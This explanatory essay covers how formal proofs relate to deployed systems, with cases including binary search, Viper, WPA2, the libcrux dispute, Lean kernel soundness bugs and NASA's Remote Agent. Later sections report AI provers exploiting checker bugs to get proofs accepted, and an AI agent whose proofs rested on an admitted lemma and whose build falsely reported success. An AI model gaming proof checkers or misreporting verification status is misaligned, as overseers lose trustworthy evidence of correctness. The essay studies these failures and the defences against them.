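# The gap between the verified model and the deployed artefact in safety assurance

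## What a formal proof covers and what it takes on trust

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system does what its designers require. Engineers use it where a fault could kill people or expose secrets, as in aircraft controls, railway signals, reactor shutdown systems and cryptographic libraries. A test checks a program only on the inputs tried, while a proof can cover every possible input. For large systems, a program called a proof checker checks each inference and accepts or rejects the proof.

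A formal proof is about a model, which is a mathematical description of the system written in a formal language. The deployed artefact that controls an aircraft is a binary, a file of machine instructions, running on a particular processor. Safety assurance, the work of giving people good grounds to trust a system, needs a claim about the artefact. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, describe the difference as one between deductive and inductive statements. A theorem is deductive because it follows from axioms by rules. "This flight computer will not fail" is inductive because it is a claim about the physical world, which later observations may overturn. No observation can refute a sound proof, but for the same reason a proof alone cannot establish anything about the machine.

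### A chain of descriptions

A system usually has several levels of description between what people want and what runs. The specification is the highest level, a formal statement of what the system must do and what conditions are assumed about its surroundings. It is followed by a design model that fixes the algorithm or architecture, source code in a language such as C or Java, the binary compiled from that code, and finally the hardware.

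The relation that ties these levels together is refinement. Take a behaviour to be one complete history of what a system does, and write beh(X) for the set of all behaviours that X can exhibit. A concrete system C refines an abstract system A when

beh(C) ⊆ beh(A),

so that the abstract description allows everything the concrete one can do. A specification of sorting might allow equal items to come out in any order. A program that always keeps their original order refines it, because it merely picks one of the permitted outcomes.

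Two levels often use different vocabularies, such as a queue at one level and an array with two pointers at the next. The proof then also needs a rule for translating concrete states into abstract ones. The prover usually shows that the starting states correspond, and that whenever the concrete system takes a step from corresponding states, the abstract system can take a matching step. Induction extends this to whole histories.

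Refinement proofs can be chained together because set inclusion is transitive. If the binary refines the source code, the source code the design, and the design the specification, then the binary refines the specification. Different teams can therefore prove different links, even years apart. The machine-checked proof of CompCert, a C compiler, covers the step from C source to assembly language (a readable form of machine instructions), but not the final conversion into a binary. If the specification meets a requirement on single histories, such as "the two valves are never open together", then everything below it in the chain does too, without further proof.

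Refinement does not preserve secrecy. Suppose a specification lets a program print either 0 or 1, whatever the password is. A program that always prints the first bit of the password refines that specification, because both outputs are allowed, but it leaks that bit. A system with no behaviours at all also refines any specification, so provers have to show separately that the program makes progress. Two refinement proofs can be chained only if the description they share is the same in both, under the same semantics (the mathematical definition of what programs in a language do when run).

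The composed theorem has the form

H₁ and H₂ and … and Hₙ together imply beh(binary) ⊆ beh(specification),

where each link contributes its own hypotheses and the chain inherits them all. These belong to the trusted base: everything that must be correct for the proof to hold of the running system, but that nobody has proved. The proof checker is in it too, and so is the semantics of each language and the model of the processor. One false member is enough to void the guarantee, however much careful proof surrounds it.

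Some of the trusted base never appears on a list of assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot examined a proof by Khakpour and colleagues that, on a common type of ARM processor, a program does not leak information to another program in a separate region of memory. ARM's manual marks the results of some instructions as "UNKNOWN", which means they can vary from moment to moment. The formal model, around 7,000 lines long, represents every such result by one fixed constant. Someone could therefore use the model to prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, which is false of real chips. Murray and van Oorschot judged the flaw harmless for the property Khakpour's team wanted to prove, and that seems right, but finding out required a close reading of the definitions. Even the top-level theorem can be hard to read. The computer scientist Benjamin Pierce needed about a person-week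 to understand the main result about seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, well enough to teach it.

### A proof about the wrong integers

Binary search is simple enough to show both a complete guarantee and the gap in it. The routine searches a sorted array for a value by keeping two positions, low and high, between which the value must lie if it is present. At each step it inspects the midpoint, (low + high) / 2 rounded down, and discards the half that cannot contain the value.

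The proof needs low ≤ mid ≤ high. Over the unbounded integers, if low ≤ high, then low + high lies between 2·low and 2·high, so half the sum lies between low and high. Rounding down cannot take it below low, because low is an integer. The routine therefore never reads outside the array. It also discards the midpoint in every round, so the interval keeps shrinking and the search ends.

Java's standard integers have 32 bits, so a sum of two positive integers that exceeds 2,147,483,647 wraps round to a negative number. Let low be 1,200,000,000 and high be 1,300,000,000. Their true sum, 2,500,000,000, does not fit, so the machine stores 2,500,000,000 − 2³², which is −1,794,967,296. Half of this is −897,483,648, and the program tries to read the array element at that negative position. The running program therefore has a behaviour that the model lacks, so the inclusion required for refinement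 fails.

*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported this fault in a routine that Bloch had written for Java's standard library. It had been there for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The same line appeared in Jon Bentley's 1986 textbook *Programming Pearls*, even though Bentley had proved the routine correct and then tested it. The fault occurs only with arrays of about a billion elements or more, which nobody had in the 1980s.

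Bentley's proof of his binary search missed the overflow because it treated integers as unbounded. A proof over 32-bit integers would have caught the fault, since it would have required showing that low + high never exceeds 2,147,483,647, and nothing in the program implies that. Bloch concluded that proof is not sufficient and programs need testing too. But Bentley did test the program, and the tests missed the fault because no array was big enough, so the case supports the narrower conclusion that a proof should use the same integer arithmetic as the running program.

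In Java, the simple repair is to compute the midpoint as low + (high − low) / 2, which gives 1,250,000,000 in the example and cannot overflow. The first C repair Bloch published still added two signed numbers. In 2008 Antoine Trux of Nokia pointed out that the C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, which allows a compiler to produce code that breaks the fix. Bloch then changed the repair to add unsigned numbers.

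### Can anyone prove a machine correct?

Better arithmetic in the model cures Bloch's bug. In the 1980s several writers argued that a gap would remain however good the models became.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with a false alarm in October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, signalled a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. Officers discounted the alarm, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith distinguishes the computer, the model and the world. He argues that logic has a precise theory of how programs and descriptions relate to the model, but that there was no theory of how the model relates to the world. The false alarm came from a mismatch between the model and the world, because the system's model did not account for the moon. Proving the program against a formal specification would not have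 exposed this omission, because both would have relied on the same model.

Smith wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. For example, the specification of a factoring program might require it, given C, to produce A and B such that A × B = C. A program that answers 1 and 14 when given 14 provably meets this specification. If the specification also forbids the answer 1, a program could still answer −1 and −14. Smith still thought proofs were worth attempting, because people find many errors while trying to construct them. On this account, simulation cannot close the gap between the model and the deployed artefact, because it runs inside the same model.

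Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that deduction can settle questions about algorithms, because they are logical structures, but that running programs are physical causes, known only through experience. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". His main target was C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, who had called programming an exact science in which all the consequences of running a program could, in principle, be deduced from its text.

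Ten researchers (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) replied in *Editorial Process Verification*, calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They complained that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field promised absolute certainty about hardware. Fetzer responded in the same pages that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had promised just that. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless, and argued that nobody should pursue it in the belief that it guarantees performance. The two sides were closer than they sound, since neither held that a theorem guarantees how a physical chip will behave.

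The remaining question was how much the gap matters. Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* reviewed the dispute for mathematicians in 1989. In one reply it covers, Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) argued that the difference between a physical AND gate and the Boolean function of the same name is too small to worry about, and that verification is a physical science that aims at accurate prediction. Barwise largely agreed that verification works like any other applied mathematics. He found both sides mistaking a model for the thing it models, an error he called the "Fallacy of Identification". He thought that models of computers are better than most, but that models of their users and surroundings are far worse, and that modelling the solar system "is a piece of cake" by comparison. The rising moon example also involved a flawed model of the surroundings.

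The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that Barwise had left the words "in any given environment" out of Hoare's sentence. Those words make Hoare's claim conditional on the machine and its system software, though Barwise answered that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

Later replies have mostly clarified the terms. Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what executes, so the impossibility claim is clearly about code. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offered a short refutation, which is that every running program provably meets a specification that is always true. This shows that such proofs are not strictly impossible, but it doesn't help anyone whose specification rules out some behaviour. The later position of Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer,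 is more telling. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Leveson wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is very nearly Smith's thesis of 1985.

### Viper

Engineers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a UK Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed the Viper microprocessor for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. A British company sold software and support for the chip, which was advertised as proved. The engineers kept the design simple so that people could reason about it, and described it at four levels. The top level specified how each instruction changes the memory and the visible registers. The second, the "major state" level, split an instruction into a sequence of events. The third, the "block model", showed units such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, partly as a diagram. The lowest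 level was the circuit of logic gates.

Avra Cohn of Cambridge University did the upper-level proofs under contract. Cohn's 1989 paper, *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, reports that the proof of the major state level against the top level was complete. But both levels used the same formal expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not check how the unit worked and by itself "does not actually ensure very much". Cohn also derived the effect of every instruction in the block model, which took several million inference steps, but for practical reasons never finished comparing the results with the top level. To Cohn's knowledge, nobody had formally proved anything at or near the gate level, which a member of the design team had checked by an unusual kind of simulation. The top-level specification also left out resetting the chip and its ability to time out when memory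 fails, so no proof against that specification could cover either.

The work turned up minor mistakes in the top-level specification and the major state model, but none appeared in the manufactured chips, apparently because the manufacturer had worked from different documents. If a model can contain errors that the chip does not, a correct model is weak evidence that the chip is correct. Cohn also swapped two line names while translating the block diagram into logic, kept deriving plausible results from the faulty version, and noticed the mistake only late, through unsystematic inspection.

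The advertising omitted all of this. One brochure promised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification, and another extended the claim to the gate-level design. Cohn wrote that the second claim could be called false, and that such assurances could have catastrophic results in safety-critical use.

Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, passed on a *Computer Weekly* story that Teknis, an Australian firm building a railway signalling system around Viper, was threatening to sue for misrepresentation. The story also quoted the American consultants Computational Logic, who had written in a report for NASA that Viper "has not been formally verified"; the project's former chief scientist had indicated agreement with the report's conclusions. Brock and Hunt (1991), both of Computational Logic, found insufficient evidence for the gate-level claim in *Report on the formal specification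 and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor*.

In January 1991 Charter Technologies, the company licensed to exploit the chip, issued a writ against the ministry for negligent misrepresentation, alleging that the design had no proof. The ministry denied it. According to a newspaper report reprinted in the RISKS Digest (1991), Charter ceased trading on 2 May and dropped the case, so the court never ruled on what "proven" means. Three weeks later a defence minister, Kenneth Carlisle, told Parliament that Viper "was verified by the best methods available" and that nobody had found an error in its design (Hansard, 1991). His statement is compatible with Cohn's findings if "design" means the circuit, since the errors Cohn found were in higher-level descriptions.

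MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw the affair as a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". There was such a disagreement, but much of the trouble arose because people called the chip "verified" without naming the levels of the models involved, which Cohn advised against. A buyer who had asked for those levels would have learned that the proofs stopped well above the gate level.

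The same question applies at each link of a software chain:

| Link | What a proof can establish | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What people want → specification | Nothing directly, because wishes are not formal objects | A missing requirement (factors of 1 and 14) or a missing part of the world (the moon) |
| Specification → design model | The specification allows every behaviour of the design | Features that the specification never mentions, such as Viper's reset |
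| Design model → source code | The code carries out the design | Code that computes differently from the model, such as integers that wrap round |
| Source code → binary | Translation preserves behaviour | Compiler faults, or source code whose effect the language leaves undefined |
| Binary → hardware | The binary behaves as required on a model of the processor | A chip that departs from its model, for instance a memory cell that changes when nothing has written to it |

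## Wrong specifications, unchecked proofs and faulty proof checkers

Viper's buyers needed to know which levels the proofs covered. A buyer of verified software should also ask whether the specification is right, whether anyone has run the proofs through a proof checker, and whether that checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Problems with any of these can arise before the code is compiled.

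### Specifications that allow too much

Suppose a sorting routine takes a list a and returns a list b, and its specification requires only that b be in order:

b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ.

Suppose a sorting routine takes a list a and returns a list b, and its specification requires only that b be in order. A routine that always returns the empty list provably meets this specification. The specification must also require every value to occur exactly as often in b as in a. If it required only that the same values occur in both lists, the routine could turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2] and lose an item. One test would expose a routine that always returns the empty list, but similar omissions can go unnoticed for years in specifications too long to check at a glance.

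Contradictory assumptions do more damage, because every statement follows from a contradiction. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) gives an example in Coq (since renamed Rocq), the proof assistant used to verify CompCert. A developer wants to assume that some outside constant n is a natural number below 10, but types n < 0 instead of n < 10. No natural number is below zero, so Coq will now accept a proof of anything, including the correctness of a broken program. The developer can guard against this by proving that at least one value satisfies the assumption. The value 0 satisfies n < 10, but the proof fails for n < 0, which reveals the typo.

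A specification can also be consistent and correct but leave out something an attacker can exploit. WPA2, for many years the standard protection for Wi-Fi, starts each connection with a four-message handshake in which a client and an access point agree on a fresh session key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that the handshake keeps this key secret and confirms each side's identity to the other. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published an attack on WPA2 that contradicts neither result.

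The client installs the session key when the third message arrives, and starts numbering its packets from an initial value. The key and the packet number together determine a keystream, a string of random-looking bits that the client combines with the packet's contents. A packet number must therefore never recur under the same key. If the client's answer gets lost, the access point sends the third message again. The client then installs the same key a second time and restarts the numbering. An attacker can force this by blocking the answer. Writing ⊕ for the bit-by-bit "exclusive or", two packets m₁ and m₂ encrypted with the same keystream k give

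c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂,

so the keystream cancels, and anyone who can guess one packet can read the other. The attacker never learns the session key, which is why the 2005 theorems still stand. Their model did not cover the installation of keys, so it had no way to express the missing requirement, which is that a client must not install the same key twice.

AI systems that write both code and proofs run into the same problem. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a study of security software written by AI coding agents, describes an implementation of FrodoKEM, a key-exchange scheme. One routine packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest parameter set but wrong for the larger ones. The tool had accepted every proof obligation about run-time errors, and the code passed the official tests for the smallest set. Only the known-answer tests for the larger sets,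 which compare outputs with published correct ones, exposed the fault.

Some specification errors are discovered when a proof fails. *KVerus* (2026), which describes an AI system that writes proofs for Rust code, reports that the system repeatedly failed on part of a memory manager called CortenMM. The specification lacked two conditions that the proof needed, and a human expert added them. A failed proof can expose an error only when the error makes the theorem false or unprovable. If a sorting specification doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input, the proof becomes easier, so the error doesn't make it fail.

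### The libcrux dispute

Cryspen, a company that builds verified cryptography, develops the libcrux library in the programming language Rust. A tool translates the Rust code into F*, a language with its own proof checker, which the developers use to prove that the code meets a specification. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*, published on 5 February 2026, contrasted the library's advertised "highest level of assurance" with a list of bugs. Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software released a paper the same day and kept revising it until June.

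In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) now counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a companion library, hpke-rs. Nine are in unverified code and four are in specifications or proofs. One of the nine, a byte-order fault, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, a 32-bit counter in hpke-rs silently wraps round to zero, and the library then reuses numbers that must never repeat under the same key, much as WPA2 clients did.

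A third is in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures. ML-DSA is an American standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Under the standard, the verifier must reject a signature if any number in one part of it reaches γ₁ − β in size, where γ₁ and β are fixed parameters. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* showed that the code used 2γ₁ − β instead. For the smallest parameter set, this made the limit 262,066 instead of 130,994. The encoding cannot represent anything above 131,072, so the check could never reject a signature. The build settings excluded this module from proof.

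The order of claims and replies matters here, because each side quoted the other.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Symbolic Software publishes its first findings, all in unverified code |
| 12 February | Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replies |
| 12 February | Symbolic Software answers with two errors in specifications and one in a proof |
| 17 February | Symbolic Software reports two faults in the running ML-DSA code |
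| 19 February | Symbolic Software adds an error in an ML-DSA specification |
| 4 March | Cryspen merges fixes for both faults in the running ML-DSA code |

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far, and invited people to look for some. That fairly described the bugs reported up to then. Symbolic Software took up the invitation in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, where "CE Labs" means Cryspen.

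The easiest of the three errors to follow concerns ML-KEM, the matching American standard for exchanging keys. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits each, and later expands them again. Both steps divide and round to the nearest whole number. A program can round a division by N by adding N/2 and then discarding the remainder. Compression divides by q = 3,329, so it adds 1,664. Decompression divides by 2^d, so it should add 2^(d−1):

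Decompress(y) = ⌊(3329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋.

The specification added 1,664 in both places, apparently because someone had copied the line. When d = 4, the standard expands y = 0 to ⌊8/16⌋ = 0, but the specification expands it to ⌊1664/16⌋ = 104.

| d | y | Value under the standard | Value under the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1665 | 2496 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 104 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
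| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Symbolic Software wrote that the two disagree on every input for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses. This is true for 1, 4, 5 and 10 but not for 11, where 1664/2048 rounds down to zero and only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs give wrong results. The error is still real and had been in the file since the first version in August 2024.

The same file omitted a step in encryption. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials quickly by converting them with a relative of the Fourier transform, and it has to convert the product back before adding anything to it. The specification left out the conversion back, so it added numbers in two incompatible representations. In both cases the Rust code was correct and the specification was wrong. The remaining error was a lemma, or helper theorem, about a function that reads 12-bit values. It stated that every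 result fits in a single bit, although the results range from 0 to 4,095. A developer had added the lemma in a change described as "remove admit".

Admitting a statement in a proof assistant means accepting it without proof. Developers do this to get on with other work, and it is harmless as long as everyone knows which statements have been admitted. Libcrux had a build setting that controlled whether its slow modules were checked. It was off by default, so F* accepted those modules' proof obligations without sending them to the solver. The custom proof procedure behind the false lemma also admitted every goal in this mode. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no script or automated job that turned the setting on. The project's status page listed the module as fully verified, but a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax". Separate settings admitted the proof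 that would have linked the encryption code to the two wrong specifications.

The two specification errors survived because nobody ran the proof. The code computes the standard's function and the specification defines a different one, so a valid proof that they agree could not have gone through, and the failure would have led someone to the mistake. Symbolic Software argued that completing the proofs would only have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition, which cannot be right for these two errors.

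Bhargavan had written on 12 February that Cryspen runs its proofs automatically on every change, and that contributors must reverify all the code before a change goes in. That fits the build settings only if "all the code" excludes the admitted modules, which a reader would not guess. Bhargavan did say in the post that parts of libcrux were unverified, that the library was still a pre-release, and that users should ask which guarantees they could expect. But the status page contained a specific, false claim about one file.

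The fourth error in the specifications and proofs is in a file for ML-DSA that defines what certain Intel multiplication instructions do. The file defines x·y as x·x, but it also states several properties of multiplication as axioms, for example that multiplying by zero gives zero. The definition and the axioms contradict each other, since 3·0 would be both 9 and 0. The file hides the definition from the solver, which is given only the axioms, and the axioms quoted are true of real multiplication. A proof that uses nothing else would therefore still hold for the processor, though Symbolic Software concluded that the proofs resting on this file are worthless. A later proof that unfolds the definition could establish any statement, even a false one. Symbolic Software agreed that the running code was unaffected.

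So none of the four errors in specifications and proofs caused a fault in running software. Symbolic Software (2026) later ran its own ML-KEM test suite on a newer release of libcrux, and 54 tests passed, 24 were skipped and none failed. The exploitable bugs were in unverified code, where Bhargavan had said they usually are.

The two sides also disagreed over how the bug reports and fixes were handled. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes, and then merged the same fixes under the chief executive's name. In its *Security Policy*, Cryspen asks people to report vulnerabilities privately and warns that it will close proposals that ignore this. GitHub's advisory *Bug-Fixes in `libcrux-ecdh`, `libcrux-ed25519`, `libcrux-psq`* (2026) credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the bugs and rates the overall severity as low. Symbolic Software has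 since released a competitor to hpke-rs, so it has an interest in the dispute, but anyone can check its calculations.

Bhargavan's better evidence comes from HACL*, an older library that he helped to build and that Firefox and Linux use. A tool generates its 135,000 lines of C and assembly from about 245,000 lines of verified F* code, and 1,800 lines of unverified C connect the result to each platform. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the high-level specifications and had to change code and proofs. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C, for instance in code that handles byte order on platforms the developers had not tested. This record supports the claim that proof removes most bugs from the code it covers, but it also shows that specifications need checking even in a project run by experts.

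### Testing specifications and running every proof

If a computer can run the specification, developers can test it like a program, and the official test vectors that come with a standard are the natural inputs. Each vector pairs an input with the correct output. Libcrux's developers ran such vectors on their Rust code, which helps to explain why the code was right. If they had also run them on the F* specification, both ML-KEM errors should have shown up, since each changes the ciphertext. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen was experimenting with specifications in Rust, which would make testing them routine.

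Ordinary test vectors miss some faults. An honest signer never produces an ML-DSA signature above the limit, so a test suite must include a deliberately invalid signature to reveal that the verifier's check does nothing. The tests for one parameter set also missed the FrodoKEM fault.

Developers can also prove consequences that they expect a correct specification to have, but they must choose them well. For ML-KEM, an obvious candidate is that compressing a decompressed value returns the original. The faulty specification passes this test. Let r = ⌊(3329·y + 1664)/2^d⌋ be the wrongly decompressed value. Compression then computes ⌊(2^d·r + 1664)/3329⌋. By the definition of r, 2^d·r is at most 3329·y + 1664, so

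2^d·r + 1664 ≤ 3329·y + 3328 < 3329·(y + 1),

and the result cannot exceed y. A similar calculation shows that it cannot fall below y for any d up to 11. The two uses of 1,664 compensate for each other. A better consequence to prove is that the decompressed value lies within one half of 3329·y/2^d, which is what rounding means. The faulty version fails this at once.

These measures help only if the proofs are run. A project can ensure this by checking every proof automatically on each change, including the slow ones, and failing the build if any required proof is missing or admitted without proof. If that takes too long, the proofs could run nightly instead. Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both, but large differences in how the projects documented their limits and ran their proofs. Another ML-KEM library, mlkem-native,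 lists for users the gaps in its own argument: the specification may not capture what people mean, the model may not reflect the real system, and the formal argument may not be trustworthy.

Automatic checks are more pressing when an AI writes the proofs, because possibly no one has read them. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) audited an AI agent's attempt to prove that a C implementation of the SHA-256 hash function uses memory safely. The agent had written specifications for all 25 functions but proofs for only 11. Its own files contained no admitted statements (statements accepted without proof), but the proofs depended on an admitted lemma in an installed library. The audit also found a build that reported success with six required files missing, because it checked only the files that existed.

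*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) took more precautions. Its system wrote the internal specifications and proofs for one production library in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99. The result counted only if it passed eight automatic checks, including checks for edits to files the agent had no permission to change, changes to the tools, and proofs copied from the project's history. The system took the top-level specification and a trusted library as given, so people still had to get those right.

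### When the checker accepts a false proof

A proof checker is itself a program with bugs, so its designers try to keep the part that must be correct small. In Coq, the procedures that search for proofs can be arbitrarily complicated, because they must produce a complete proof that the kernel then checks step by step. Coq can accept a false theorem if the kernel has a bug, but a bug in a search procedure only causes a proof to fail.

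Monniaux and Boulmé quote an estimate that people have found about one critical bug a year in Coq. Coq's developers keep a public list of these bugs and rate many of them by the risk that someone triggers them by chance. Some were easy to trigger, such as one that made three releases of version 8.10 multiply large integers incorrectly on 32-bit machines. The developers rate its risk as critical because it affected every computation with a standard large-number library. Other bugs require deliberate tampering, such as editing a compiled proof file by hand. The list for version 8.20 still had six unfixed entries.

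Many of the bugs were in two evaluators that developers had added to the kernel for speed. A separate checker, coqchk, does not contain these evaluators, so rechecking a proof with it avoids those bugs. One of Coq's developers found a different bug by running coqchk on a large library of mathematics.

Monniaux and Boulmé consider the danger from Coq bugs small for CompCert. A bug would have to let through a wrong compiler optimisation by accident, and the optimisation would have to look harmless on inspection and fail too rarely for testing to catch it. They assume that CompCert's designers would not exploit a bug on purpose. That is reasonable for researchers who want a working compiler, but not for a proof downloaded from a stranger or written by an AI system trained to get proofs accepted.

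An AI prover can exploit a faulty proof checker without hostile intent, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards any trick that gets a bad proof accepted. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) mentioned a bug found by an AI prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and suggested that the model may have treated the step as legitimate reasoning. Rute also noted that testing the prover on blatantly false statements might not reveal the problem, because the model may not try to prove those and may still go wrong on subtler ones.

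On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1. The disproof was a deliberate exploit of Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians and software engineers use. Lean's kernel accepted it, and Lean reported that it used no axioms. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the exploit to the kernel.

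*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) explains that the kernel did not properly check one kind of expression inside certain type definitions. An attacker could make the kernel treat a value of one type as a value of another, and so prove that 0 = 1. Brossard's exploit also relied on a collision, in which Lean computes the same short identifying number for two different expressions. Nobody would stumble on this combination while proving a theorem about a compiler, but a program that searches for ways past the kernel might. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, expected more such cases, commenting that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

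Lean (2026) dates the release that fixed the bug to 28 July, although Brossard's advisory of 2 August still said that no stable release had the fix. More importantly, the two accounts disagree about nanoda, a checker that another developer wrote independently in Rust, which had also accepted the false proof. Brossard concluded from this that independent rechecking was no defence against the flaw. Lean's developers say that nanoda did not have this flaw but had an unrelated one, which its maintainers had just fixed, and that Kumar's proof exploited both.

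De Moura had argued for several independent checkers in *Who Watches the Provers?* in March 2026, and Kumar's proof shows what they can and cannot do. If two checkers each wrongly accept a given faulty proof with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors are independent, both accept it with probability p₁p₂. This greatly reduces the risk from honest mistakes. But an attacker chooses the proof, and needs only one known bug in each checker and a way to combine those bugs in one proof. Adding checkers makes such an attack harder but not impossible.

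Different checkers may also fail in the same way. Lean's developers run a public "Kernel Arena" that tests three dozen checkers on valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026, the official kernel and nanoda both rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Six other checkers accepted the same invalid proof, although some of them, judging by their names, are variants of one program. An independent checker is therefore most useful when its design was not copied from another checker and someone has tried hard to break it.

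*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) describes a Lean proof checker written in Lean and an ongoing effort to prove it correct. It presents machine-checked proofs about parts of the checker and reports that the work has exposed one soundness bug. Some checker must still accept these proofs, so this approach reduces how much people must take on trust but doesn't eliminate it.

Lean's developers offer a tool called Comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources. It builds the proof in a sandbox, where malicious code cannot tamper with the checker, then exports the proof and replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox. It also confirms that the proof is of the requested theorem, since a dishonest prover could otherwise prove something easier under the same name. Comparator did not stop the July exploit because the kernel it relied on had the bug. Lean's developers advised anyone who must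 guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

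## From a design model to source code

A sound proof checker can confirm that a design meets its specification, but programmers still have to write source code that follows the design. Mistakes in this step are hardest to find in concurrent software, where several processes run at once and a fault may appear only when their steps happen in one rare order. Model checking addresses this problem by searching every possible order.

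A state of the model consists of the value of each variable and the point that each process has reached. A transition is one step by one process. The model checker starts from the initial state, finds every state reachable in one step, then every state reachable from those, and records each one so that it doesn't explore it twice. If it reaches a state that violates the stated property, it prints the path to that state, called a counterexample. If it runs out of new states first, the property holds in every behaviour of the model.

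The number of states grows rapidly as processes and variables are added. Three processes of ten steps each have 11³ = 1,331 combinations of positions, and eight such processes have about 214 million. One 32-bit counter can multiply the total by about four billion. Engineers call this state explosion, and to avoid it they usually check a model that leaves out most of the program.

### Remote Agent

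NASA's Remote Agent was an AI system that planned and carried out a spacecraft's activities without step-by-step commands from the ground. NASA tried it on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how a group at NASA's Ames Research Center analysed part of the system during its development in 1997 and returned to it after a failure in space.

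The 1997 analysis covered the core of the Executive, the component that runs the tasks in a plan. The group translated about 3,000 lines of LISP by hand into a 500-line model for SPIN, a model checker. The model kept the operations on a table of locks that stops two tasks from making conflicting demands, such as turning a camera on and off, but left out most other details and allowed only a few tasks. Building it took about twelve person-weeks. SPIN checked each version in at most 20 seconds, and the versions had between 3,000 and 200,000 states.

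The group checked that every task releases its locks before it ends, and that if a condition on the spacecraft no longer holds, every task that depends on it eventually stops. They found five errors using SPIN's counterexamples. One left locks unreleased, three let tasks continue after a condition no longer held, and one only wasted work. The programmers said that testing would probably not have found these errors.

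One error was in a monitoring process that compares the lock table with the state of the spacecraft. When it finds nothing wrong, it checks whether the count of events has changed since it last looked. If not, it waits for the next event. The process can miss an event as follows (the counts are only for illustration):

| Step | Monitoring process | Rest of the system | Event count |
|---|---|---|---|
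| 1 | Finds the lock table consistent | | 7 |
| 2 | Compares the recorded count, 7, with the current count | | 7 |
| 3 | | A condition breaks and sends a signal | 8 |
| 4 | Starts to wait for a signal | | 8 |

The signal at step 3 wakes only processes that are already waiting, so the monitor misses it and does not respond to the problem. The group recommended putting the comparison and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code that other processes cannot interrupt.

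Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. By the next morning it had met 70% of its objectives, but then its Executive stopped. Two of the Executive's processes had deadlocked, each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. The rest of the spacecraft was healthy, and Remote Agent completed the remaining objectives in a six-hour run on 21 May.

The cause was a missing critical section between a comparison of event counts and a wait, the same error as in the monitoring process. This time it was in a different part of the software, which, as Havelund and colleagues explain, programmers had written after the 1997 analysis ended. Nobody had given SPIN a model of that code, so it could not have found the fault. The 1997 results applied to the lock-table code as it then stood, and knowing about the error there did not prevent someone from repeating it elsewhere.

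After the failure, the Ames group spent a weekend looking for the fault in the source code without being told where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, partly because they recognised the pattern from 1997. Others wrote a small Java model of those lines, and a model checker found the deadlock, which more than 300 hours of system tests on the ground had never triggered. This shows the advantage of model checking over testing once someone has modelled the right code. Readers had already narrowed the search, however, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether model checking alone would have found the fault.

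Every error that SPIN found in the 1997 model was a real error in the LISP code, but the group had not shown that every error in the code would appear in the model. A clean result for the model carries over to the code only if beh(code) ⊆ beh(model), the inclusion used for refinement. Limiting the number of tasks in the model removes behaviours and so breaks this inclusion.

### Checking the source code directly

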